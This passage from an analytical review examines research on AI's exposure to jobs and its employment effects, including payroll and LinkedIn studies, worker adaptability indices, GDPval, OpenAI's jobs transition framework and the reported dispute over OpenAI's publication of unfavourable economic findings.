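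Raw usage data has its own bias, because no company's customers are a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, changed only the platform that supplied the usage data in an employment study. The estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business data from a single company gave effects with opposite signs.

### Employment since ChatGPT

Predicting what happens to jobs is a harder test, and beta has a weak record on it so far. Anthropic found no correlation between beta and the US government's projections of job growth to 2034, although those projections may be wrong. Anthropic's own index did slightly better: projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five established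 measures, including the 2023 scores, explained about 30% of the variation.

The best-known evidence that exposed workers are faring worse concerns the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by GPT-4's beta. In the August 2026 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in the other three. The paper's abstract reports this as a 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

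The gap rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% on the same measure. The paper's first version reported 13%, but that figure adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so comparing it with 19% overstates the rise. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

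Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and employment trends in exposed and unexposed jobs already differed somewhat before ChatGPT. Anthropic found weaker signs of the same pattern in a government survey, using observed exposure. Young people started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference, and unemployment among exposed workers had not clearly risen.

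Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dispute the timing. They posted the paper in January 2026 and revised it in October. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups in each state. Exposed groups normally have a much lower risk than the rest, but that advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and did not keep shrinking afterward. The change closely followed interest rates. Once the researchers allowed rates to affect exposed jobs differently, whether a month fell before or after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

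They also examined the careers of 10.6 million people on LinkedIn. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models handle well found work faster after the release and, if they went into highly exposed jobs, started on higher pay. This suggests that AI had not made their skills worthless.

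The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither finds mass displacement, and unemployment claims are a poor measure of joblessness among people in their early twenties, many of whom have never held a job that would entitle them to benefits. The LinkedIn evidence is the more direct challenge because it covers new graduates and puts the start of their difficulties before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. In the data Ogut and Yin used, exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021 as professional work went remote, which fits the first part of that reply.

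The effect of interest rates is harder to separate statistically from that of AI, because rates rose just before ChatGPT's release and stayed high as it spread. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, the gap for young workers kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The unemployment claims data end earlier, in October 2025, and the LinkedIn job records end in December 2024. It is plausible that the end of the pandemic boom and higher rates started the decline and that AI has since added to it, but the published evidence isn't enough to determine how much.

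Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's research in Denmark, sometimes cited as contrary evidence, addresses a different question. Lund and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard used the 2023 scores only to choose which occupations to follow, then studied the adoption of chatbots. Frank and colleagues describe a second wave of Danish survey and administrative data in which nearly everyone at workplaces that supported chatbots used them, with no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users already earned different amounts before ChatGPT. The lack of an effect on pay is compatible with the American results, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has come through hiring rather than base pay. People who already have jobs could be doing as well as before while employers hire fewer newcomers.

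Several recent studies avoid relying on occupational scores by comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. These studies do not use the random assignment that the 2022 agenda proposed.

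## What the authors and OpenAI did next, 2024–2026

*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four from the 2023 paper, measures which companies employ people in exposed jobs, not which have adopted AI. It combines the occupational scores with counts of each firm's employees by occupation from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company.

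A firm's exposure is the average score of its workers' occupations. If 60 of a firm's 100 employees work in an occupation with a beta of 0.5 and the other 40 in one with a beta of 0.2, the firm's beta is 0.38. Across 7,894 publicly traded US firms, average exposure was 17% for alpha, 47% for beta and 77% for zeta. Firms with more technology workers and more AI-skilled staff tended to score higher, and large firms scored higher than small ones.

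The scores differed more between the three measures than between firms on any one measure. Labaschin and colleagues take this as a sign that building language models into corporate systems could bring large productivity gains. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the gap between 17% and 77% consists entirely of E2 tasks, and the firm data show where people with those tasks work but not whether their employers have the extra software the tasks require. Two insurers with the same mix of staff get the same score even if only one of them uses AI. Firms also report much less adoption than their exposure would suggest, perhaps partly because employees use chatbots without telling managers.

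### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, ask which workers would manage best if exposure did lead to job losses. They built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce, and compared it with beta. The index gives equal weight to four things:

- **Savings:** the median worker's liquid wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
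- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Location:** how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where people in the occupation work.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They then rank the occupations against the whole workforce, so a score of 75% means an occupation's average worker is better placed than three-quarters of US workers.

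More exposed workers are, on average, better placed to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50 between beta and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, while 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the whole workforce, are in the bottom quarter.

| Occupation | Beta | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
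| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100% | 111,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants (not legal or executive) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

The last three occupations in the table account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers, so the total depends heavily on a few exposure scores. The cutoff for high exposure is 46%. If general office clerks had scored 45% instead of 50%, up to 2.5 million people would not have been counted. Given how much scores vary between raters, the finding that clerical workers are the most vulnerable seems more reliable than the exact number.

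The encouraging finding about everyone else rests mostly on savings and location, which have correlations of 0.59 and 0.43 with exposure, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills. The skills measure also doesn't account for whether the jobs a person could move into are themselves exposed. A web designer whose skills suit many kinds of office work looks adaptable on this measure, but would be less so if AI reduced hiring across all of them. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that historical patterns may not hold if AI makes whole skills redundant in many occupations.

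The index also reveals little about the young people in the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. It measures how well people could recover from losing a job, but many of these young people were never hired. An occupation can score well because its established workers have savings, even if the people trying to enter it have none.

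Manning now works at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Rock is still at the University of Pennsylvania. Mishkin's and Eloundou's current employers are less clear.

### A chief economist takes over

In October 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can). Fortune (2024) reports that the team's staff moved to other teams, and that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had left in the months before August. AGI Readiness's economic research group, which Mishkin had led, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had just become OpenAI's chief economist.

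The 2022 agenda presented economic research as part of AI safety, with findings that might affect whether and how OpenAI released a model. In a foreword to a 2026 report, Chatterji describes the job as finding out where the economy is already changing and sharing the data with workers, firms and policymakers. This is close to informing governments, the agenda's most convincing purpose, but the foreword does not mention release decisions.

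Chatterji has since worked with Rock, one of the 2023 authors. In *Transformative AI and Firms* (2025), they and Eduard Talamàs propose research questions about how companies would adapt if very capable AI were available in every field.

### Records of use and graded work

OpenAI published two large studies in September 2025 that relied less on guesses about what models could do. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Tom Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues used software to classify messages from consumer accounts so that no person read them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending some 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Writing was the most common use at work, and in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied.

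These records show what people use a chatbot for, which the 2023 raters could only guess. They don't include evidence of whether using it saved anyone time, and they exclude the accounts that companies buy for their staff, where much of the effect on jobs would presumably begin.

The other study, GDPval, tested models on samples of real work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan, from 44 mostly desk-based occupations. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's on a public subset of 220 tasks, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

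GDPval addresses one of the main weaknesses of the 2023 labels, which came largely from people who knew language models well but not the jobs. Its graders know the job and judge finished work. Grading is still subjective, and two experts agreed on which piece of work was better only about 71% of the time. The tasks also come with instructions and background files, whereas a large part of many jobs is working out what needs doing and getting information from colleagues. A high score gives more reason to believe that a model can produce the document, but estimating how much of the job that represents still requires something like O*NET.

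### The dispute over unfavorable findings

Cunningham left OpenAI in the same month and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His METR page, *Tom Cunningham*, mentions the ChatGPT study. In December 2025 the magazine WIRED reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research with unfavorable findings. At least two employees had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. In his farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

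Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". Futurism's *Closed Book* quotes Kwon as saying the point was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". Kwon argued that OpenAI puts AI into the world and is therefore expected to do something about the results. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the team's research covers possible disruption as well as benefits.

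Kwon's message is easier to interpret than the anonymous accounts because its exact wording is available. It doesn't rule out publishing bad news, but a researcher who has to attach a solution to each problem will publish some problems late and others never. Outsiders can't see the studies OpenAI chose not to release, so they can use its later publications to test only the strongest form of the accusation, that OpenAI no longer publishes unwelcome findings at all.

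### Sorting jobs by more than exposure

OpenAI's main jobs report of 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), puts 18% of US jobs at relatively high risk of automation in the short term and another 24% in occupations where employment may fall as the work changes. A further 12% could grow because of AI, and 46% are likely to see less change for now. Like the 2023 authors, Richmond says the figures are not forecasts of job losses.

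Richmond calls exposure alone "too blunt" to show which jobs AI will disrupt first, but still measures exposure with the 2023 labels, counting E2 tasks in full and weighting tasks by time. The report also measures whether a job needs a human, for example because the law requires a licensed person to sign off, clients want a relationship, or the work is physical. Its third measure is how much more of a service people would buy if the price fell by 10%. If they would buy 15% more, demand is elastic, and cheaper output could support more jobs even though each unit takes less labor.

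GPT-5.4 supplied the estimates for both measures, so this part of the framework has the same weakness as exposure scores from a single model. Richmond calls the demand estimates the least directly observed part and says they mostly agree with published research. For teachers, however, they range from −0.3 to −0.45, while the published figure used for comparison is −0.72. The report lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should put them with the jobs that grow, but *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's short web version of the report, gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganize.

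Richmond tested the framework by comparing it with work-related ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025. The last column below is the share of working time in which workers use AI, divided by the share in which they could use it.

| Group | Exposed share of task time | Share where ChatGPT is in use | Use as a share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Will reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
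| Could grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond emphasizes that ChatGPT use is about three times higher in high-risk jobs than in those facing less immediate pressure, and treats this as support for looking beyond exposure. But exposure is also about three times higher in the high-risk jobs. Adjusted for exposure, ChatGPT use in the high-risk group is only slightly higher than in the group facing little change, and lower than in the group expected to grow. The old exposure scores predict use fairly well in these data, and it is hard to see what the new categories add.

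Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) presented the threefold difference as a fact about bookkeepers, data-entry keyers and similar workers. But OpenAI did not know its users' occupations. It matched their messages to O*NET tasks, so a shop owner's request for help with the accounts counts toward use in bookkeeping.

Unemployment doesn't follow the categories either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.6 percentage points in the group facing the least change and by 0.3 points in each of the others. According to the web version, AI's effects may appear in hiring, entry-level openings or wages before they appear in layoffs. That fits the payroll evidence on young workers.

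Later in the year, OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* applied the same method to EU member states. The team also began to question an assumption behind the 2023 scores, that tasks belong to particular occupations. For *Work at the Frontier*, the researchers sampled work messages from ChatGPT Business users who had given their department and role. Most messages (61.5%) concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks that O*NET assigns to a different occupation. This last group made up more than two in five of the occupation-specific messages.

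If people keep borrowing tasks from other occupations, a fixed list of each occupation's tasks will describe their work less accurately over time. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found in September that some of these borrowed tasks had become a regular part of how people use AI. A November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, also in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

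### The Economic Research Exchange

In June 2026 OpenAI opened some of its data to outside economists through the Economic Research Exchange. Each selected project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor, and approved data on how people use OpenAI's products. A year-long project would therefore receive $115,000. OpenAI offered neither cash nor usage data in its 2022 call, according to the current version of that call's page.

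Under its request for proposals, OpenAI chooses the projects and approves the data. Researchers see the data only under a nondisclosure agreement, and the data never include conversations. They must also share interim findings with OpenAI's economists. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis but must coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure, among other things, "appropriate context". The terms don't specify who decides if the two sides disagree about context, or whether a researcher could publish over OpenAI's objection. A project can meet its minimum requirement with a memo, so an awkward result might not have to be made public.

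After the WIRED report, the simplest reassurance would have been an explicit right to publish after a fixed period. The published terms are preliminary, so the final contracts may include one.

The cohort that OpenAI named in August has 19 researchers in 14 entries. They include Edward Miguel of Berkeley, Zoe Cullen of Harvard, and Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, whose Danish research found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings. These are established academics with reputations to protect, which gives them some leverage if OpenAI dislikes a result.

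The Exchange's first research question is how to "move beyond AI exposure" and measure which occupations are gaining or losing work. The Exchange encourages designs that can show cause and effect, and the medium-term projects may test specific interventions. Manning and colleagues had wanted to give a model to randomly chosen firms and follow them for years, but the longest Exchange projects last twelve months. A comparison group would also be hard to find by 2026, since most firms that want a language model already have one.
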